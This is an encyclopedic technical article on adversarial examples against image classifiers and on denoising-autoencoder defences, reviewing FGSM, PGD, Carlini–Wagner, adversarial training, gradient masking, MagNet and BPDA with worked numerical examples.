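# Hidden-layer denoising autoencoders as a defence against adversarial examples

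## Adversarial examples, gradient attacks and denoising autoencoders

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In the standard case, the input is a photograph, and each pixel changes too little for a person to notice. An image classifier (a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes) then gives the wrong class, often with high confidence. One of many proposed defences puts a denoising autoencoder between two layers of the classifier. This is a small network trained to recover the clean version of a corrupted vector, and here it cleans up the activations that pass between the layers. Lamb, Binas and colleagues at Mila, the Montreal machine-learning institute, proposed this design in *Fortified Networks* (2018). They called a hidden layer followed by such an autoencoder a fortified layer.

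The defence combines hidden-layer denoising autoencoders with adversarial training, in which a model is trained on adversarial examples made against the model itself. Adversarial training gives a good deal of protection on its own, so the question is how much the autoencoders add, especially when the attacker knows they are there. Judging that takes some familiarity with how the attacks work and what a denoising autoencoder learns.

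### What the attacker may do

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported adversarial examples in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the change to an image that most increased the network's prediction error, and found that a hardly perceptible change could make the network misclassify the image. The same change could also cause errors in a different network trained on a different subset of the data.

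Comparing defences requires a measure of how small a perturbation is. The clean input is x, a list of pixel values, and the altered input is x + δ. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common measures of δ: the number of pixels changed (L0), the Euclidean length (L2), and the largest change to any single pixel value (L∞). Lamb and colleagues, like much of the field, used L∞. The attacker may raise or lower each pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation budget, so the allowed inputs fill a box of side 2ε centred on x.

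Some papers state ε on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, others on the 0-to-255 scale of image files. A common budget for small colour photographs is 8/255, or about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. Very large budgets are meaningless, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 on that scale can turn any picture into uniform grey. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) raised this objection in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

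Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) assume the attacker also knows the defence and, if it uses random numbers, their distribution but not the particular draws. A white-box attacker can therefore compute gradients through the autoencoders in a fortified network.

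A black-box attacker has no access to the model's weights or gradients, but definitions differ on what else is available. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines such an attacker as one who can only observe the model's outputs, while Lamb and colleagues also allowed access to the training set. A common method is to train a substitute network and craft adversarial examples against it, relying on them to fool the target model too. This can work even through a camera. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed adversarial pictures of a washing machine, and an image-recognition app misclassified them when it viewed the printouts through a phone's camera.

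The standard measure of a defence is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is only an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest attack within that budget, because a better attack may succeed on images where the tested one failed.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when the network gives little probability to the correct class y. An attacker leaves θ alone and changes x to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a cheap way to do this by treating the loss as linear near x:

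L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ, where g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

The gradient g holds one number per pixel value: how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the procedure that also drives training, delivers it in a single backward pass. Now the attacker wants the largest possible g·δ with no coordinate of δ beyond ε. Since g·δ is just a sum of separate terms gᵢδᵢ, each coordinate can look after itself, and the best choice for each is the full ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ. That gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

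x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Under the linear approximation the loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient.

For a linear classifier, the effect of a perturbation on the score can be calculated exactly. Suppose the score has weights (0.5, −1, 2), with positive scores assigned to class A and negative scores to class B. An input has a score of 0.3, and the attacker can change each coordinate by at most 0.1. To lower the score, the attacker moves each coordinate against the sign of its weight, so δ = (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). The score changes by −0.05 − 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.35, to −0.05, which is class B. Of the eight ways to move all three coordinates by the full 0.1, only this one flips the class. The next best lowers the score by 0.25, to 0.05.

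With three coordinates the attacker needs a fairly large budget, but images have far more coordinates. An image in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. If every weight had size 0.01, a budget of 8/255 would shift the score by about 0.96 when the signs of the changes all match those of the weights, while random signs would typically shift it by less than 0.02. Each change is tiny, but they all move the score in the same direction, so the total shift grows with the number of pixels while the L∞ size of the perturbation stays the same.

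In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM with a budget of 0.25 to raise a good network's error to 89.4% on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. A logistic regression that distinguished 3s from 7s had 1.6% error on the original images and 99% under attack.

It is not fully settled why such a crude step works on a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks are too linear, because designers choose components that behave linearly to make training easy. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements on piecewise linear networks that go against the literal version of that claim. A clean input and its FGSM counterpart lay on different linear pieces, with more pieces along the FGSM direction than along a random one. Yet Carlini and Wagner found that a network's output for the target class, before conversion to a probability, was close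 to linear along the path from a clean image to an adversarial one, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can hold, because a path may cross many pieces whose slopes hardly differ.

Theory now supports the weaker claim that one gradient step is often enough to change the predicted class. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that in a convolutional network with random weights, a single step of gradient descent changes the class with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, the step has an L2 length of order ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input coordinates, and this is essentially the shortest length that works. The proof shows that the gradient barely changes within a small ball around the input. It assumes smooth activation functions, a fixed number of layers and widths that do not grow too much from one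 layer to the next. The result covers only untrained networks, so it leaves open how far training can fix the problem.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

FGSM computes the gradient once and then commits the whole budget to it. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, spends the budget in instalments and looks at the gradient again each time:

1. Start at the clean input x, or at a random point in the box around it.
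2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by a small step size α, in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project the result back into the box: wherever a coordinate has moved more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest edge. Clip to the valid pixel range as well.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.
6. Restart the whole procedure from other random points, and count the input as robust only if every run fails.

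In symbols, with Π for the projection, steps 2 to 4 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Kurakin and colleagues had introduced a version without random starts, called the basic iterative method. They changed each pixel by 1 per step on the 0-to-255 scale and took just enough steps to reach the edge of the box.

PGD's extra steps can help when the loss is curved. Suppose the loss along one coordinate changes by 4δ − 40δ², and the perturbation budget is 0.1. The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM jumps to δ = 0.1, where the change is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and the attack has gained nothing. PGD with a step size of 0.025 moves to 0.025, where the slope is still positive, and then to 0.05, where it stops at the top of the curve with a gain of 0.1. Random starts and restarts instead help when the uphill path from a starting point leads to a poor local peak, or when there is no uphill path.

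Real networks are curved enough for this to matter. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error under FGSM is around 63 to 69% for budgets anywhere from 2 to 32 out of 255, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). Sixteen times the budget buys almost nothing. Mądry and colleagues measured the gap between FGSM and PGD on networks that had been through adversarial training, with these accuracies in per cent:

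| White-box attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2 | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8 | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3 | – |

On CIFAR-10, the same network's accuracy under FGSM and 20-step PGD differs by more than ten points at the same perturbation budget. A claimed gain of two or three points under FGSM is therefore much smaller than the error from using FGSM to measure robustness.

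Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and ran it until the loss levelled off. The final points lay far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better than PGD. This was reasonable for their networks, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for a network with unusual parts. The field later moved to AutoAttack, a standardised set of attacks.

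### The Carlini–Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and push the loss as high as it will go. The attack of Carlini and Wagner turns this round: it looks for the smallest perturbation, in L2 length, that makes the network output a chosen wrong class t. It minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is the largest output among all the other classes minus the output for t, cut off below at zero. ("Output" here means the logit, the raw number for each class before conversion to a probability.) So f reaches zero once t has drawn level with its strongest rival. The constant c sets the exchange rate between staying close and fooling the network, and a binary search looks for the smallest c that still does the job. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, the attack writes it as ½(tanh w + 1) and optimises w, which may take any value.

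Carlini and Wagner tried seven objectives for f, and cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss, performed worst. Their attack succeeded on 100% of images against defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The label "CW" in a results table does not always mean this L2 attack. Mądry and colleagues, for instance, used it for PGD within an L∞ budget, with the Carlini–Wagner objective replacing cross-entropy.

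### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on clean data. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, looks for weights that make the average loss small after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over inputs x and their labels y. The inner maximum is an attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attack's output. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so each training step approximates the solution by running an attack against the current weights, then updates the weights to classify the resulting adversarial examples correctly. The next step needs new examples because the network has changed.

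Goodfellow and colleagues trained on adversarial examples made with FGSM, giving equal weight to clean and adversarial inputs, and reduced their MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD, with seven steps per example on CIFAR-10, which makes training take several times as much computation. They also found that when the perturbation budget was large, networks trained with FGSM overfitted to the narrow set of examples it produces and had no robustness against PGD. Adversarial training lowered their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

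A network's size also affects its robustness. When Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the width of their networks, the larger ones resisted single-step attacks better, even without adversarial training. Very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every input. A defence that inserts extra layers, such as an autoencoder, also adds parameters, so a fair comparison has to check whether other layers of the same size would have helped as much.

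### What a denoising autoencoder learns

An autoencoder maps a vector to an internal code and back. Its encoder f produces the code, its decoder g rebuilds the vector, and r(x) = g(f(x)) is the reconstruction. Copying the input unchanged would be a perfect solution and a useless one. In 2008 Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues ruled it out by corrupting the input first and training the network to return the clean version. With squared error, and Gaussian noise n of standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the loss of a denoising autoencoder (DAE) is

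E‖r(x + n) − x‖²

averaged over the data and the noise. A DAE can work on pictures or on hidden states, the vectors of activations at an inner layer of a network. The mathematics is the same.

To do this well, r has to learn where the data lie. Most settings of 3,072 pixel values look like static, and photographs occupy only a thin region of the space, which researchers call the data manifold. The hidden states that real pictures produce have their own manifold. *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (Alain and Bengio, 2012) describes the compromise that r reaches in training. The function r must preserve differences along the manifold to tell real examples apart, but it can flatten differences across the manifold, which are more likely to be noise.

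They also made this precise. Let p(x) be the probability density of the data. For the best possible r,

(r(x) − x)/σ² → ∇ log p(x) as σ → 0

The left side is the correction that the autoencoder applies, divided by the noise variance. The right side is the direction in which the probability of the data increases fastest. Subtracting the input of a well-trained DAE from its output therefore gives a vector that points towards more probable data, even though training never uses p explicitly. Earlier work had established this link for autoencoders of a particular form, as *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) recounts, but Alain and Bengio's result does not depend on the form.

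The gradient estimate can be checked with a one-dimensional example. Suppose the data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5, so its variance is 0.25. The best guess at the clean value, given a corrupted value x, is x/(1 + 0.25), which maps 2 to 1.6. The estimated gradient of log p(x) at 2 is then (1.6 − 2)/0.25 = −1.6. The true gradient is −x, which is −2 at this point, so the estimate has the right sign but is 20% too small in magnitude. With σ = 0.1, the estimate is −1.98.

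The shortfall arises because p was taken to be the density of the clean data. Arponen, Herranen and Valpola (2017), in *On the exact relationship between the denoising function and the data distribution*, proved that the formula holds exactly for Gaussian noise of any size if p is the density of the noisy data. In the example the noisy data have variance 1.25, so the gradient of their log density at 2 is −2/1.25 = −1.6. The proof uses the fact that the r(x̃) with the least squared error is the average of all the clean points that could have produced the corrupted point x̃, weighted by their probability given x̃. A Gaussian centred at a clean point x has a slope at x̃ equal to its height there times (x − x̃)/σ². Averaging this slope over all clean points gives the gradient of the noisy density, and dividing by that density shows that the mean correction r(x̃) − x̃ is σ² times the gradient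 of the log density. As σ shrinks, the noisy density approaches the clean one, which gives Alain and Bengio's limit.

Putting DAEs into a classifier is appealing in theory because, if an attack pushes a hidden state off the manifold, the autoencoder's correction should point back towards it. But the theorem describes the best possible r, and training only approaches that function where training examples fall. In the Gaussian example, a point at 10 lies about nine standard deviations out even for the noisy data. No realistic training set contains anything near it, so that region adds almost nothing to the loss whatever r does, and the correction there is just a by-product of the network's shape.

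Alain and Bengio trained a DAE on points along a spiral in the plane, and in some runs the arrows at points away from the spiral led to places with no data. Their well-known picture of arrows leading back to the spiral comes from runs they say they chose as among "the most visually appealing". More noise in training widens the region the DAE covers but blurs the density it learns. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that the DAE is limited at points far from the data, and they rely on larger noise to address this.

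There are two further gaps even close to the data. The arrow points towards probable data, regardless of class. If the data sit at −1 for one class and +1 for the other, again with σ = 0.5, the best denoiser maps 0.2 to 0.66 and −0.2 to −0.66. When an attack moves a point from +1 to just past the midpoint, the denoiser therefore moves it further towards −1, the wrong class. Lamb and colleagues also cite work that found adversarial examples on the manifold, where the autoencoder has no departure to correct.

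The other gap is between random noise and perturbations chosen to cause errors. Gaussian noise with σ = ε has about the same Euclidean length as an FGSM perturbation of size ε, but its direction is random, and in a high-dimensional space a random direction is usually nearly orthogonal to the attacker's. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier, as a control, on inputs with random noise as large as the attacker's budget. FGSM still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, compared with 89.4% for the network with no such training. The comparison is loose because a classifier is not a denoiser, but the result is a good reason to train a hidden-layer DAE on adversarial hidden states as well as noisy ones, as Lamb and colleagues did.

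### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is apparent robustness that arises because a model's gradients mislead the attack, though adversarial examples still exist within the budget. In the PGD example above, the curved loss makes FGSM fail even though there is a damaging point halfway along its step. Training can produce this kind of curvature by itself. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a network can reach a low loss on single-step adversarial examples either by becoming robust or by curving its loss surface near the data so that the single step leads somewhere harmless. They found such curvature in an ImageNet network trained with single-step adversarial examples. A white-box single-step attack caused 26.6% error, while perturbations made on a different, undefended network caused 36.3%. Full knowledge of the network should not weaken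 an attack, so the gradients must have been misleading. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) shows the effect developing during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. At first FGSM and PGD raise the loss about equally, but by the end PGD raises it far more.

Gradient masking was common among published defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference for 2018, all presented as robust to white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly, using attacks designed to get around masking. One of these attacks, BPDA, replaces a component that makes gradients hard to compute with a simpler approximation when calculating them. Their attacks did not break standard PGD adversarial training.

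Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of gradient masking: single-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, attacks with unlimited perturbation size fail to reach 100% success, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, and allowing larger perturbations does not raise the success rate. Lamb and colleagues used checks of this kind to argue that masking did not explain most of their gains. Any one of these signs is good evidence of masking, but their absence is only weak evidence that a defence is free of it. Athalye and colleagues partly acknowledged this when they wrote that the list might not cover every case.

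In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and shows none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation. On 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, an adversarially trained network kept 50.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and adding noise to the weights raised this to 60.6%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise before taking a step, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise.

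## 2014 to early 2018: Denoising autoencoders placed before the classifier

The simplest way to defend a classifier with a denoising autoencoder is to denoise every image before classifying it. If r is the denoiser and f the classifier, the defended system computes f(r(x)) for an image x. The classifier does not need retraining, and one denoiser may protect several classifiers. Gu and Rigazio (2014) first proposed this defence in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, and their experiments also revealed its main flaw.

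### Cleaning the image first

Gu and Rigazio attacked four small MNIST networks by searching for slight perturbations that produced a chosen label. The attack fooled each undefended network at least 99.6% of the time. The stronger of two simple blurs reduced a convolutional network's error on adversarial examples from 100% to 43.8%, but raised its error on clean images from 0.9% to 4.0%.

Autoencoders did much better. One kind learned to map adversarial examples back to the original images, and clean images to themselves. Placing it before the classifier reduced error on adversarial examples to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when they came from a different network than the training examples. A standard denoising autoencoder, trained on images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 and no adversarial examples, reduced the error to between 4.9% and 11.5%.

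Gu and Rigazio then attacked the autoencoder and classifier together as one network. The table gives the average distortion the attack needed, which they computed from the squared changes to the pixels. A lower number means the network was easier to attack. The last column shows a different defence, which uses no autoencoder.

| Network | Classifier alone | Autoencoder in front | Contractive penalty |
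|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder-based, 400 units | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

Adding the autoencoder made every network easier to fool, and the convolutional network could be fooled with 60% less distortion. These results are for autoencoders trained on adversarial examples, but Gu and Rigazio reported the same weakness in the standard denoising autoencoder. They suspected that an autoencoder trained without regard to classification has blind spots of its own.

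Their remedy, the Deep Contractive Network, drops the autoencoder and trains the classifier to react less to small changes. Ideally the training loss would include a penalty on the derivative of the output with respect to the input. That is expensive to compute, so they penalised the derivative of each layer with respect to the layer below:

loss = L(t, y) + Σⱼ λⱼ ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖

Here t is the correct label, y the output, hⱼ the hidden state at layer j and h₀ the input. The full derivative is the product of the layer derivatives, so if every factor is small, the product is small. The penalty is stricter than it needs to be, since a product can be small even when one factor is large. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that the penalty limits the network's capacity.

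The penalty raised the required distortion by 8 to 27% and the clean error by up to half a percentage point. The attack still succeeded on every image. Adding Gaussian noise to all layers of the 200-unit network during training achieved much of the same gain with less computation, giving a distortion of 0.099, against 0.102 with the penalty.

### Differentiating through the denoiser

The stacked attack works because a denoiser is just another set of layers. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

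∇ₓ L(f(r(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = r(x)

where J(x) is the denoiser's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each of its outputs with respect to each of its inputs. Backpropagation runs back through the classifier as before and then carries on through the denoiser. The attacker needs no new method, only the denoiser's weights.

A linear example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that both coordinates of every clean input are equal, and the denoiser replaces each coordinate with their average. The classifier's score is 3z₁ − z₂, and a positive score means class A. The clean input (0.08, 0.08) scores 0.16. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 who ignores the denoiser lowers the first coordinate and raises the second, which gives (−0.02, 0.18). Without the denoiser, the score would drop to −0.24, but averaging restores (0.08, 0.08) exactly, so the score returns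 to 0.16 and the attack fails.

Multiplying the classifier's gradient (3, −1) by the transposed Jacobian gives (1, 1). An attacker who uses this gradient lowers both coordinates to −0.02. The denoiser does not change that point, because its coordinates are equal, and the score is −0.04, which is class B. So a denoiser that completely defeats the first attack still fails against the second. In this example, it does reduce the amount by which the attacker can shift the score from 0.4 to 0.2. Averaging never enlarges a perturbation, but a trained neural network may enlarge perturbations in some directions, and an attacker with the full gradient will find those directions. That would explain how Gu and Rigazio's autoencoders made matters worse.

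### MagNet

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) accepted that a white-box attacker could treat the defence and classifier as one composite classifier, and they designed their defence mainly for weaker attackers. MagNet consists of autoencoders trained without adversarial examples. Some are detectors, meant to catch images far from the data manifold. They reject an image if its reconstruction error is too large, or if the classifier's output changes too much when it is given the reconstruction instead. Another autoencoder is a reformer, meant for images close to the manifold. The classifier receives the reformer's reconstruction of each accepted image.

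MagNet did very well against an attacker who knew the classifier but not the defence. The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack reduced the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier to 0% accuracy, while MagNet scored 93.7%, counting rejected adversarial images as correct. On clean images, MagNet lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 86.8%. When Meng and Chen removed the detectors and ran the attack through the reformer, accuracy dropped to roughly zero.

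They therefore proposed a "graybox" setting, in which the attacker knows everything about the defence except its weights. They trained eight autoencoders, with a penalty for resembling one another, and picked one at random as the reformer. Accuracy was about 81% against examples made for any one of the eight. This is close to the seven-in-eight chance that the defender picks a different autoencoder from the one the attacker prepared for. Accuracy is about 93% when the two differ and zero when they match. The result depends on the attacker preparing for only one autoencoder.

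In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for a single perturbation that would get past all of them. Their objective was the sum of the squared length of the perturbation, the classifier's loss on each reformer's output, and the amount by which each detector exceeded its threshold. They also made their detectors stricter than MagNet's, so that the adversarial examples would pass the real ones with some margin.

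These examples worked against the real defence 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, although Carlini and Wagner never used its weights. The average L2 distortion rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10, so MagNet made the attack a little harder, but the images still looked almost unchanged. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a distortion of 0.45 changes each pixel value by about 2 on the 0-to-255 scale.

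Carlini and Wagner also broke APE-GAN, a similar defence whose cleaning network comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator learns to produce outputs that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real data. The standard attack, with the cleaning network included in its loss, succeeded every time. In one comparison, the adversarial images were an average distance of 4.3 from their originals before cleaning and 5.8 after it, so cleaning had amplified the perturbation.

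### Taking the loss from hidden layers

Pixel denoisers can fail even when the attacker does not target them. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a denoiser for ImageNet to minimise the pixel distance between denoised and original images. On their main test set with a budget of 16/255, it reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. Liao and colleagues compared the activations for original and denoised images layer by layer and found that the small remaining error grew through the network until, at the top layer, it was nearly as large as it would have been without the denoiser.

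They kept the denoiser in front of the classifier but measured its error inside:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖₁

Here x̂ is the denoised image, x is the clean image, and f_l is the activations at layer l of the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. One version compared activations at the last convolutional layer, and another compared the logits.

The logit version reached 75.2% accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 69.2% at 16/255, compared with 69.8% and 58.0% for ensemble adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean images was 76.2%, half a percentage point below the undefended classifier's. Its output images contained more pixel noise than the adversarial images did, so the denoiser was partly adding a perturbation that made the image easier to classify without restoring the photograph. A system built on the convolutional version beat 106 other teams to win a 2017 competition for defences.

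Liao and colleagues called their attacks "white-box", but the attacks used the gradients of the classifier without the denoiser. They conceded in a footnote that others would call such attacks "oblivious". Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. With a budget of 4/255, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% and could also make the model assign every image to any class the attacker chose. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reduced accuracy from 75% to 0% with a budget of only 2/255.

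Uesato and colleagues defined a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between its true adversarial loss and its loss under that attack. The guided denoiser's apparent robustness was entirely due to obscurity. For defences that block gradients, they suggested estimating the gradients from the loss alone. Their attack adds a small random pattern of plus and minus signs to the input, subtracts the same pattern from the original input, compares the two losses, and averages over many patterns.

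Liao and colleagues justified their weaker test by arguing that attackers of real systems rarely have the weights, so black-box robustness matters more. Uesato and colleagues counted the guided denoiser as progress in the black-box setting. Athalye and Carlini replied that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present, and that even a black-box attacker may know which one. Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet supports this reply, because they needed to know only the defence's design to build copies of it.

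Researchers still propose denoisers of this type. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) puts an autoencoder in front of an object detector. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses a more recent kind of generative training to clean radio signals, and reports accuracy under PGD at least 20.58% higher, in relative terms, than adversarial training. Such a gain is evidence of white-box robustness only if PGD attacks the denoiser and classifier together.

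### Obfuscated gradients and BPDA

The denoisers in MagNet and in Liao and colleagues' system are ordinary differentiable networks, so standard attacks can compute gradients through them. Other defences of the time contained steps with no usable gradient, and in February 2018 Athalye and colleagues showed how to attack those too. They used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design rather than learned in training, and distinguished three kinds.

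Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a non-differentiable step, such as rounding, or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence makes random choices. A single gradient may therefore differ greatly from the average, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that run a long loop of computations on each input. The attacker can sometimes avoid differentiating the loop by writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop would leave unchanged, and searching over z.

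BPDA deals with shattered gradients, and it can also bypass a long loop. For a defence g in front of a classifier f, it works as follows:

1. Run the current image through the real g and then through f, and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate the loss through f as far as the output of g.
3. In place of the derivative of g, use the derivative of a smooth function that behaves similarly. A denoiser changes its input only slightly, so the identity function will do. Its derivative is 1, and the gradient passes through unchanged.
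4. Take a step on the image, project back into the budget, and return to step 1.

Suppose g rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no gradient to follow and leaves the image unchanged. With BPDA, if increasing a pixel would raise the loss, the attack moves it from 0.52 to 0.53, 0.54 and so on. The rounded value stays at 0.5 until the pixel passes 0.55, then jumps to 0.6. The forward pass has to use the real g because the attack needs the classifier's gradient at the input the classifier receives. Using the approximation in both the forward and backward passes can fail completely, as Athalye and colleagues found with a defence called PixelDefend.

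PixelDefend resembles a denoising autoencoder. It uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one nearby, through a long computation that is hard to differentiate. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier against perturbations of up to 0.031. BPDA cut this to 9%. Athalye and colleagues also put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier and found that it added no robustness.

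Another defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. It seemed to make adversarial training less effective. The combination had a reported accuracy of 80% at the same budget, but BPDA reduced this to 30%, well below the level for adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues attributed the loss to the weak attack that had generated the training examples. Adding a component to an adversarially trained network can therefore make it less robust if the component weakens the attack used in training.

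Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the nearest one that a GAN's generator can produce, was the only defence they did not fully break. They found adversarial digits among the generator's outputs, with 1.46 times the distortion needed to fool the classifier alone. A perfect projection onto the generator's manifold would leave these digits unchanged, so they would still fool the classifier. The actual projection is an imperfect search that changes them, and the defence kept 55% accuracy on MNIST under BPDA. Some of the remaining protection therefore came from errors in the projection, which counts against the idea that returning inputs to the manifold makes them safe.

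Three of the nine defences in the study had shattered gradients, two had stochastic gradients, and two had vanishing or exploding gradients. The other two were forms of adversarial training. Standard PGD training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and the other kept 15% at about half that budget.

Two of the study's warning signs of masking had already appeared in the designers' own tests. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% under a black-box attack using examples transferred from another network. An attack with no limit on the perturbation fooled even the weakest model defended by Defense-GAN only 30% of the time.

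Such checks can't help if the tester leaves the defence out of the attack, as happened with the guided denoiser. Athalye and colleagues therefore asked for an adaptive attack, designed after the defence is final, and for a new one whenever the defence changes. They noted that BPDA may give a more useful gradient even when a component is differentiable, so it is also a reasonable test for autoencoders inside a network.

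### Earlier work on hidden states

Before 2018, denoising of hidden states had been used for other purposes. *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks* (Rasmus, Valpola and colleagues, 2015) used it to learn from few labelled examples. In a ladder network, each training image goes through the network twice, once clean and once with Gaussian noise added at every layer. A decoder reconstructs each layer's clean hidden state from the noisy one, and the squared error is added to the classification loss. With 100 labelled MNIST digits and the rest unlabelled, this gave a test error of 1.06%, compared with 21.74% for a baseline trained on the labelled digits alone. At test time the network classifies without added noise and without the decoder, so the denoising influences the weights learned in training but does not correct the hidden states of test inputs.

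Ladder networks also faced a problem that pixel denoisers don't have. A network can't change its input images, but it can make its hidden states constant, which makes them trivial to denoise. Rasmus and colleagues prevented this by normalising each layer's activations. In *Deconstructing the Ladder Network Architecture*, Pezeshki, Fan and colleagues (2015) removed components one at a time and found that, as the number of labels grew, most of the improvement came from the noise in each layer, and the reconstruction loss mattered less.

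Warde-Farley and Bengio (2017), in *Improving Generative Adversarial Networks with Denoising Feature Matching*, trained a DAE on the hidden features that a GAN's discriminator computes from real images. They used the DAE's output for each generated image as a target, so the generator learned to produce images with more probable features. This method uses the same pull towards the data manifold to train a generator.

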